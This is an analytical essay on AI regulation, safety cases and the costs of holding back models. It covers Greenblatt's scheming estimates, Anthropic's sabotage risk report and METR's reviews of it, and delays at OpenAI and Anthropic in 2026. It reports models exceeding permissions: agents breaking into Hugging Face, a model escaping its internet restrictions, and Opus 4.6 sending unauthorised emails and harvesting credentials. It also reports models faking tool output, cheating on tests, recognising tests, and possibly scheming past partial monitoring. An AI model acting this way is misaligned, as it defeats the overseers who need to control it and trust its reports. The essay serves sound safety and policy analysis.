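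Anthropic made a similar choice with the later Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but added protections anyway. The company has called the period when tests give no clear answer a "zone of ambiguity", and expects that developers may spend a long time in it.

How many models the rule catches in that zone depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a company must comply only once someone shows that its model has crossed the threshold, the rule will tend to catch too few models, because the company can point to any step of weapon-making that the tests did not cover, and nobody can ethically run the full experiment. If the company must show that its model has not crossed the threshold, as Anthropic's 2024 rule on automated research required, the rule will tend to catch too many, because any doubt the company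 cannot resolve counts against the model.

### Would the superintelligence ban cover today's models?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six listed traits. The bill calls each a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would already cover present models, and the bill's wording gives that argument a lot of support.

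The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI helped with the research, and a court might or might not count a doubling as "greatly". But as Reason observes, "automate" has no qualifier, and the sponsors stated in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

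Other traits would cover less capable models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception trait would cover a chatbot that can bluff in a card game. A court might read it more narrowly, as covering only deception that could plausibly lead to superintelligence, but a developer who relied on that would take a considerable risk.

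The sponsors appear to have narrowed the main definition. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, superintelligence included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill as unveiled covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

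The difference could have decided whether OpenAI's Astra would be banned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as able as people. Such a model matches human ability but may not exceed it. The change matters little under the list of precursors, though, because one trait is enough to ban a model that falls outside the main definition.

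Casar has responded to criticism that the bill is too broad by pointing out that it would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His response is fair for narrow tools, such as a program that reads X-rays. But a general-purpose model would avoid the pause only if it lacked all six traits, and the models that researchers would most want to use are the most likely to have at least one.

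Reason is therefore right that the Act is broad. Whether that is a mistake depends on how dangerous the models are, and the sponsors evidently think today's models are dangerous enough to justify it. The clearest false positives would be older chatbots, which can deceive but which people have used for years without a catastrophe. That record makes it hard to believe that possessing a copy should be a crime.

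The penalties would probably add unseen false positives, because a developer that is unsure whether its next model will have one of the traits might well decide not to train it. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants a federal AI agency, but opposes the proposal because its ban is permanent and unilateral.

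### How likely are present models to be dangerous?

Among models that really do meet the capability threshold, the number of false positives depends on how common dangerous misalignment is. The published assessments suggest that it is uncommon. Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that it had missed severe misalignment, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low.

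A low estimate of the number of dangerous models is compatible with plenty of bad behaviour. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were misaligned, but they caused no catastrophe. A very large number of models could therefore be misaligned while almost none were dangerous, and only the number of dangerous models determines how many false positives a rule produces.

Some people inside the AI companies sound far more alarmed, but mostly about future AI. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, as believing that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Neither statement is an estimate of the risk from models now in use, so Scholz's view is compatible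 with Anthropic's view of this year's models.

The low estimates may not hold for the next generation of models. Pachocki expects the main forms of alignment auditing to degrade further as loss falls, and he expects models to recognise tests more often. Kaplan cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight. Both work for companies with a commercial interest in calling their products safe, so their doubts are more persuasive than their reassurances.

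"Very unlikely" and "low" could mean quite different numbers. The table applies three illustrative rates, which are not anyone's estimates, to 20 models above a threshold.

| Chance that each model is dangerous | Expected dangerous models | Expected false positives | Chance that none of the 20 is dangerous, if the risks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 19.8 | 82% |
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 36% |
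| 20% | 4 | 16 | 1% |

If 5% of capable models are dangerous rather than 1%, the expected number of false positives falls only from 19.8 to 19, while the expected number of dangerous models rises from 0.2 to 1. Researchers who disagree about the rate can therefore agree that most capable models would be held back without need, even though they disagree about how much danger the rule averts.

The last column is correct only if each model's chance of being dangerous is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Developers reuse training methods, and a flaw in one could affect every model trained with it. In the extreme case, a 5% rate would mean a 95% chance that all 20 models are harmless and a 5% chance that all 20 are dangerous. The expected number of false positives would still be 19, but the actual number would be 20 or zero. A regulator would most likely see a long series of pointless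 reviews and could not know that the next model was not among the dangerous 5%.

### Why the errors are hard to count afterwards

Researchers could get a better estimate by waiting a few years and counting how many of the models under the rule turned out to be harmless. This can reveal overestimates of ability, because researchers can run better tests on an old model once those tests exist and find that it never had the abilities the threshold was meant to capture.

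Harmless capable models are much harder to identify. Suppose a developer holds back a model, adds strict controls, and nothing bad happens. Either the requirement prevented a catastrophe or the model was harmless. If the requirement works perfectly, the probability of seeing no catastrophe is the same in both cases, so by Bayes' theorem the outcome doesn't change the odds that the model was dangerous.

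If investigators review a model that was held back and find that it has hidden aims and a workable plan to act on them, the hold was probably justified. If they find nothing, the model may be harmless or may have hidden its aims well. Reviews could therefore document a capability rule's successes, but its false positives would have to be inferred.

Models released without the requirement provide better evidence, but it is still limited. Suppose developers release n comparable models, and every dangerous one would cause a visible catastrophe. If the share of dangerous models is p, the probability of no catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty releases without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only values of p above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such releases.

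Those assumptions make the absence of catastrophes look like stronger evidence than it is. A scheming model might wait for a better opportunity, in which case years without a catastrophe would reveal little about it. Newer models are also more capable than the earlier ones, which may have behaved well because they lacked the opportunity to do harm. And if models share training methods, 300 releases amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials.

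## Can a developer show that a highly capable model is safe?

A developer can make a fairly good case that a model is safe if the model is too weak either to do serious harm or to hide an attempt at it. Nobody has yet made a convincing case for a model that can do both. This is a problem for requirements triggered by capability alone, because the capability that triggers them also rules out the easiest argument for safety, which is that the model is too weak.

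### How developers build a safety case

A safety case begins with a claim about one system in one use, for example that a model will not sabotage a company's research while it writes code for the engineers. The developer divides this into smaller claims, gathers evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports them. The smaller claims here might be that the model has no tendency to attempt sabotage, that it could not do so unnoticed, and that staff could repair the damage in time. If reviewers find that the monitoring software checks only a tenth of the model's sessions, they know that sabotage might well go unnoticed and that the developer is relying heavily on the first claim.

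Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and the car industry and healthcare have since adopted them. *Safety Cases* (2024) orders the arguments an AI developer could make by how powerful a model must be before the developer needs them. The first are inability and control, which Balesni and colleagues also used in their safety case sketches about scheming. For stronger models, the developer needs to argue from trustworthiness (the model could cause great harm but reliably behaves as intended) or deference (credible AI advisers have vouched for the model).

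The easiest safety argument to support is that a model can't do a harmful task. If it keeps failing at simpler tasks, even with a lot of help, it probably can't do the harmful one either, unless it is failing on purpose. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers have relatively well-established methods for this argument, but not for the other safety arguments they will need when the stakes are higher.

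Control arguments also weaken as models improve. A developer tests its safeguards with a red team, a group that tries to get past them. The result is reassuring only if the red team's best attacks are at least as good as any the model would think of. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that this assumption becomes hard to justify once a model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. The developer then has to show that the model would not attack even though it could.

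A developer that defers to AI advisers about a model's safety must also show that the advisers are reliable. Each generation of AI could assess the next, but the chance of an error would grow with each assessment. If each assessment is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, a chain of ten is about 90% reliable. The first adviser would still need a safety case that doesn't rely on deference.

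A threshold set at the ability to replace a company's research staff therefore applies to models at about the level where control arguments become hard to defend. Such models might still lack some dangerous abilities, since a model could be excellent at programming but bad at covert scheming. Anthropic's safety cases have relied on that combination.

### Three million clean trials

Suppose the developer tries to show trustworthiness by testing, and the model behaves well in all of n independent trials. The arithmetic is the same as for a run of releases without a catastrophe. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p comes from

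(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If three million trials produce no failures, the developer can put an upper bound of about one in a million on the failure rate. A single failure would raise that bound to about 1.6 in a million (4.7/n, where n is the number of trials).

An AI company can run three million trials by using thousands of copies of a model at once. But a one-in-a-million failure is not very rare when a model is widely used. A model that did something catastrophic once in ten million tasks would have a 74% chance of passing all three million trials. Over a billion tasks in real use, it would take 100 catastrophic actions on average.

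The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves safely in those, only 30,000 of the three million show how it behaves in use, and the bound is one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, as in Santos-Grueiro's argument, the tests provide no bound.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers knew that testing had limits long before software could recognise a test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose permitted probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000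 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

That same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident a tester should be after seeing no failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the software run perfectly for t₀ hours, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

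t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would have to watch it for a billion hours. A tester who wanted to be confident of a million hours after watching for a thousand would more or less have to believe before the test that the system was that reliable.

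Littlewood and Strigini also considered how much a developer's past successes should count. If a method has worked all n times it was tried, and the observer started with no opinion, the expected chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten well-behaved models in a row, the chance that the eleventh behaves well would be about 92%, which is encouraging but far from proof. The formula also assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software.

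Adding layers of protection does not avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli imagined three separate teams each writing a version of a program, with the versions voting on every output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But separate teams can make the same mistakes, and showing that they don't takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. Similarly, if alignment training fails one time in a thousand and a monitor misses one bad action in a thousand, a bad action gets through one time in a million only if the failures are independent. They may well not be if the monitor is another copy of the same model.

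Some systems turn out to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people learned this by using them. A rule requiring proof in advance would have kept them out of service.

Regulators still allowed software in aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) summarised the usual approach in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*: officials required a very low failure rate, accepted that nobody could prove it, and certified the software by another method that was not sufficient. Industrial safety has a similar compromise. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

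By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up could be trusted. With AI, there is also doubt about whether the model behaves naturally during the test.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked whether an AI company could make a safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The case would aim to show that total existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) was below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He chose this figure as roughly the level at which proceeding without further delay would be acceptable on ordinary moral views if nobody else were pressuring the company to hurry, though he had some sympathy for a 1% threshold.

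The hardest part of showing that a model is safe is ruling out scheming. Greenblatt thought scheming reasonably likely by default in highly capable models and did not expect existing tests to rule it out. If all the evidence came out well, including evidence from the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3%. He put the chance of seeing evidence that good at perhaps 15%.

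The company would still be well short of the target. Dividing the odds of scheming at 3% by the odds at 0.25% gives the remaining gap:

(0.03 / 0.97) ÷ (0.0025 / 0.9975) ≈ 12

Greenblatt put it at 13 to 1. The company could close the gap with evidence about 12 times as likely to appear if the model were honest as if it were scheming, or with controls that would prevent about 11 in 12 of the catastrophes a schemer would otherwise cause. Even this is generous, because it uses the company's entire lifetime allowance on one risk from one model and leaves nothing for stolen models or misuse by insiders.

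Greenblatt considered several ways to close the gap within four years and was not very hopeful about any of them:

- He saw about a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction in risk through control would be infeasible, at least without making the company hopelessly uncompetitive. For a fourfold reduction, he put that chance at 25%.
- He thought a breakthrough in reading models' internal workings was possible but very unlikely in time.
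- AI systems might do the equivalent of six extra years of safety research, on optimistic assumptions. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need a safety case of their own.

The company would probably also have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states, and Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this in time. Overall, he gave companies less than a 20% chance of making the case if such AI arrived within four years, but he did not think this meant a more responsible company should stop unilaterally.

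These figures are Greenblatt's own judgements, and he acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who starts out thinking that scheming is rare will find the target much easier to reach. The estimate matters less to his argument that a model can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. A company might reasonably think there is an 80% chance that scheming is no problem in its model, yet have no way to find out whether that is true. If a rule held back every such model until someone proved it safe, about four in five of the holds would be false positives.

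His forecast covers the four years to January 2029, so it is still unresolved. But companies have since begun writing cases of this kind for real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early one, written as practice for the company's future policy obligations. Anthropic published a fuller attempt in February 2026.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

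According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. This estimate excluded harm that people might deliberately cause with the model's help. The main concern was that the model might consistently pursue dangerous goals while hiding them.

For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read the unredacted report, asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and graded its argument claim by claim.

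Anthropic first argued that its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with such goals. People had used earlier Claude models widely without seeing warning signs, and Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden goal, they needed intensive further training to stop it from readily confessing. METR mostly agreed, but it thought scale and training had changed too much since Opus 4.5 for that model's record to provide strong assurance. This is the similarity problem Littlewood and Strigini described. Anthropic warned that the argument would not work for every future model, because it requires experience with a similar model that is not dramatically weaker.

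Anthropic next claimed that its tests had found no evidence of dangerous, consistent goals in Opus 4.6. The tests did find lesser misbehaviour, such as sending emails without permission, collecting login credentials aggressively, and faking the output of a tool that had failed. Anthropic thought most of this happened because the model was too eager to finish its task. METR agreed that the tests had found no dangerous goals, but this does not establish that the model had none.

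Worst-case assurance depends most on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, since otherwise its clean results would mean little. Anthropic had several kinds of evidence for this claim. When testers told the model to complete a secret task while appearing to work on another, and a monitor read its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. In another, an automated auditor working alone found seven of ten planted quirks, and one of those it missed was a model's quiet underperformance at research. But these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one of the major exercises involved a serious effort to make the flaw hard to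 find.

METR was "uncertain" about this claim, the only one of the four that it did not at least mostly accept. It expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial, a problem that Anthropic called its biggest challenge but considered adequately managed. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of the cheating was catastrophic, but METR suspected that the assessment had missed other misbehaviour.

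Finally, Anthropic claimed that the model had limited ability to reason without leaving a trace or to carry out long, complex plans. Part of the evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR accepted the claim but wanted better evidence than a small survey whose respondents might have felt some pressure.

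Anthropic then examined eight ways in which sabotage might lead to a catastrophe, such as poisoning future models' training data or planting security holes for them to use. For each, it estimated how often and how skilfully the model would have to misbehave. Frequency matters because even patchy monitoring can stop a plan that takes many steps. If a monitor catches one bad action in ten, and each is equally visible, a model that needs 50 of them has only about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice, compared with 90% for a model that needs one. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitors did not cover every internal use and had not been tested from end to end. METR recommended expanding the monitoring of the company's coding tool from about 10% of its use to nearly all of it. It also pointed out that a prompt that triggered misbehaviour in one copy of Claude might work on the copy monitoring it.

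### A conclusion more convincing than its proof

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Under a strict rule, the model would still have been waiting for approval, so that evidence would not have existed. After Anthropic revised its argument in response to the first review, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, but its review of the revised version kept the same overall verdict and reservation (METR, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the reviews, but the only redaction it obtained made one minor point reveal less about how it had trained the models.

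The gap was wider in May, when METR (2026) reviewed a separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had nothing else to rely on. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. What people had learned since the release, including from METR's own tests, was the main reason METR agreed.

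A strict rule would have created a false positive here. The reviewers believed the model was safe but thought Anthropic had not shown it, so a regulator judging the argument on its merits would have refused approval. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic was writing a report rather than seeking approval, and it might have gathered better evidence if the release had depended on it. Still, the evidence that reviewers found most reassuring came from the model's use, and a developer cannot gather that evidence while waiting for approval.

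Later cases could rely less on what models could not do. In April, Anthropic wrote an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. By then it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, but not the whole system. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to show what they cannot do.

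METR had meanwhile studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The developers are therefore getting better at writing safety cases while the easiest argument gets weaker. Outside review is also uneven. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes described their review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the company's internal report.

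### What safety engineers object to

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the engineering behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object to the focus on deployment partly because engineers normally start by identifying hazards and then change the design to reduce them. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and a successful test flight is only a small part of the argument that it is safe.

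Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments that safety cases make. In one published template for AI, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. They warn that cases like this could become "paper safety", meaning documents used only to rubber-stamp a decision. AI researchers often justify safety cases by their long use in nuclear power and aviation, but that history is no reason to trust safety cases that leave out those industries' methods.

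This criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's February case, because it covers training incentives, data filtering and use inside the company. But Anthropic wrote it about a model its staff were already using heavily. OpenAI's training guidelines are closer to what the engineers want, because they call for safety documentation before a training run continues.

Better engineering would make safety cases more credible, but it would not remove the limit on what anyone can prove. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was still little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improve the chances of success, even for ordinary software. AI developers are in a worse position because they produce a model's behaviour through training, so they cannot point to the design decision that removed a hazard, as an engineer can. If they train a model to be honest, they have to find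 out afterwards whether the training worked. They cannot yet do this by inspecting the model's goals directly, and Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them.

### Looser targets and narrower cases

When nobody can demonstrate the required level of safety, Littlewood and Strigini saw three options: go ahead with limited confidence, don't go ahead, or set a less demanding requirement. They thought lowering the requirement should be an open social and political decision about acceptable risk, so that engineers would not have to claim more than their evidence could prove.

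A looser target greatly changes the result of Greenblatt's calculation. The table shows the factor by which a developer would still have to improve the odds, depending on how likely scheming seems after the first round of evidence. The table uses his assumption that uncontrolled scheming would lead to catastrophe.

| Chance of scheming after the first evidence | Target of 0.25% | Target of 1% | Target of 5% |
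|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | 3 | Already met |
| 10% | 44 | 11 | 2 |
| 20% | 100 | 25 | 5 |

At 3%, the fourfold improvement that Greenblatt thought control would probably provide is enough for a 1% target but far too little for 0.25%. At 20%, it falls just short even of the 5% target. He agreed that a 5% case would be more viable, although he still expected it to require extremely strong security. But a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe is a very large risk to take for a product launch, and few people would accept it if asked. A looser target makes the standard possible to meet by allowing more danger, so it reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

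Limiting the safety case to one use is more attractive than covering every use. A developer could argue that a model is safe for answering customers' questions, with no access to training code or other sensitive systems, and consider later whether it should do AI research. In this limited use, the model has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, and the developer can test the safeguards on a smaller set of tasks. The developer could also choose a use that produces good evidence, such as one in which monitors can check every action before it takes effect.

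But the restrictions may remove much of the model's value. Narrow cases also have to share the overall risk limit. A company that expects to make 25 equally risky decisions under a lifetime limit of 0.25% can accept only about a 0.01% risk from each.

Another reply is that a standard can be useful even if nobody meets it. A failed safety case shows which evidence is missing. METR's objections, for example, identified thin monitoring and a weak survey. This works well if the failure leads to better evidence and the model can continue under restrictions in the meantime. Greenblatt worried that researchers would build tests that could support a safety case but would not change companies' plans if they revealed danger. Where development is likely to continue anyway, he preferred ordinary risk analysis, which estimates how dangerous the model is without requiring the developer to argue that it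 is safe.

### Which standards amount to a ban

Developers can meet a demanding rule for some models, one that requires a careful, independently reviewed argument that a particular deployment carries low risk. Anthropic came close with Opus 4.6. METR accepted its conclusion but was not fully satisfied with the evidence, and might have been if Anthropic had run a better survey, monitored the model more fully and done more work on test recognition. Developers could also establish a million-to-one bound on ordinary errors, as long as the tests resemble real use and the model has no reason to behave differently in them.

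One way for a developer to provide worst-case alignment assurance is to show that its controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were scheming. This is very demanding, but plausible for a model that works under close monitoring and is not yet as good at sabotage as the experts who test the controls. It becomes less plausible as the model improves, so a developer could pass this year and fail next year with the same safeguards.

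The other route is to show that a highly capable model has no hidden misalignment. Developers have no method for this yet, because a good enough schemer would produce the same test results as an honest model. A rule that accepts only this kind of proof is therefore a ban for now. A 0.25% lifetime limit on existential risk from AI that outperforms top experts is also a ban in practice, unless Greenblatt's estimates are far too pessimistic. Either ban would end if researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably, but nobody can say when they might.

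## What is lost while a model waits for approval?

When a model is held back, people lose the value it would have given them beyond what existing models already provide. Customers can keep using older models in the meantime, so this loss is usually far less than the value of AI as a whole. Some of the value is only delayed, since a company can still make most of its sales a few weeks late. But some is lost permanently, as when a patient dies before a delayed cure arrives.

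### Which losses are permanent

The developer's revenue is the easiest loss to recover. Most customers keep paying for the older model and can buy the new one when it is released. The developer loses money permanently if customers leave, or if the model has less time to earn revenue before its successor replaces it. Suppose a model would normally lead the company's range for six months. If its successor still arrives on schedule, a six-week hold removes almost a quarter of that time.

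Each week of waiting, users go without the extra help the model would have given them. If a programmer spends an extra hour on a task because the better model is unavailable, approving it later doesn't recover that hour. Each user usually loses little, though, and many can switch to another company's model, which hurts the developer more than it hurts them.

A delay usually postpones a discovery without preventing it, but people suffer permanent harm in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a breakthrough within four years turned the disease from 50% fatal to 95% curable. If 10,000 people a year developed such a disease, the breakthrough would prevent about 4,500 deaths a year, and a six-week delay would mean about 520 more deaths.

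A six-week wait for a model would rarely delay a cure by six weeks, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years and the model may not be the bottleneck. If the wait delayed the cure by only four days, about 50 more people would die. But Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, delaying each cure by even a few days would add up to a great many deaths. The loss also depends heavily on what the rule forbids, since scientists inside the company could keep working with the model if only its public release had to wait.

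Delaying defensive uses, such as finding software flaws before criminals do, can also cause permanent losses. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that OpenAI found while its AI agents were testing the company's own defences. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Finding such a flaw six weeks late does no harm if no attacker finds it first, but any data theft in that time can't be undone. If attackers independently discovered 1% of such flaws each week, they would find about 6% during a six-week delay. A wide release could raise that rate too, because attackers could also use the model to find flaws.

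### Putting a figure on a delay

For a delay of D weeks, a rough estimate is

cost of delay ≈ D × (weekly value with the new model − weekly value with existing models)

A company that holds back a new model for six weeks risks losing only the increase in revenue that the model would bring. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion over six weeks. That total overstates the cost of a six-week hold, because Anthropic earned the $17 billion from models it had already released and would keep earning most of that money during the hold.

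Nobody outside the company knows how large that increase would be, but the company's revenue growth suggests an upper limit. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Yicai, puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion. Revenue therefore grew by less than 48% from one quarter to the next. Some of that growth probably came from new customers for older models, so a single release is likely to add much less. The table uses three illustrative increases.

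| Length of delay | Total revenue in that time | At stake if the new model adds 5% | If it adds 10% | If it adds 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $2.6 billion | $0.13 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.65 billion |
| Six weeks | $7.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 17 weeks (about four months) | $22 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $5.6 billion |

These are still large sums, but they are revenue, not profit. Serving more customers takes more computing power, which costs money and may not be available. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of its new Astra model. A developer already short of computing power would gain less from launching another popular model, and so would lose less by waiting.

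The same method can estimate the loss to users. Suppose a new model would save a million people ten minutes more each working day than the old one. Over a six-week delay, each person would lose five hours, for a total loss of $250 million at $50 an hour. The loss could be close to zero if a rival already sells an equally good model. The estimate is least reliable for science and security, where most of the value may come from one unpredictable discovery.

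### The delays of 2026

Developers delayed training or releases several times in 2026, and none of them published a full account of what was lost. The longest known delay was to a finished model, Anthropic's Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company held it back for four months for safety. gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* reported that during the wait Anthropic gave early access to "defenders", a group that includes security experts who look for weaknesses. Limited release of this kind preserves much of a model's defensive value, but ordinary customers still have to wait.

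OpenAI's first delay of 2026 began with a finding about capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

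Of all the delays, this one came closest to having a capability-only trigger, and it was short. Siddiqui described GPT-6 Astra as already launched on 11 September, so less than about five weeks passed between the finding and the release. The finding may have delayed the release by even less, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway. But OpenAI only had to put cybersecurity safeguards in place. It did not have to prove that Astra was aligned, which might have taken far longer.

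On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra contributed to the decision. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring to more of its work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, and called the pause the company's first in response to safety concerns. 刘 reported that Altman still expected new models soon and thought the pause would affect later releases.

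OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, about 1–3% of a week's revenue at OpenAI's second-quarter rate. But this estimate covers the investigation, which the company would have needed even if training had continued.

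OpenAI's finances give a rough upper limit on the cost of the pause itself. 刘 cites press reports of $6.7 billion in revenue and a $12.3 billion operating loss for the second quarter, which imply operating costs of $19 billion, or about $1.5 billion a week. If the company had stopped all work for two weeks while paying its usual costs, it would have wasted about $2.9 billion. The real waste must have been much smaller, because OpenAI stopped only part of its training and could use the freed computers for other work.

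OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, after a research model got around restrictions on its internet access on the 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment, so it permanently lost at least some of the computing power it had already used. That loss resulted from what the model had done and would not normally follow from a precautionary hold.

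OpenAI used the pause, which ended on 1 October, to tighten security and bar internet access. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed several previously unknown flaws that the agents found. According to Reuters, the Brotli discovery came from this exercise. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. The pause therefore improved security for people who had never used OpenAI's models.

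Before the pause ended, OpenAI also held back a newer version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont gave neither the cost nor the length of the delay. Two weeks earlier, Altman had acknowledged that putting more effort into safety would have a cost, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).

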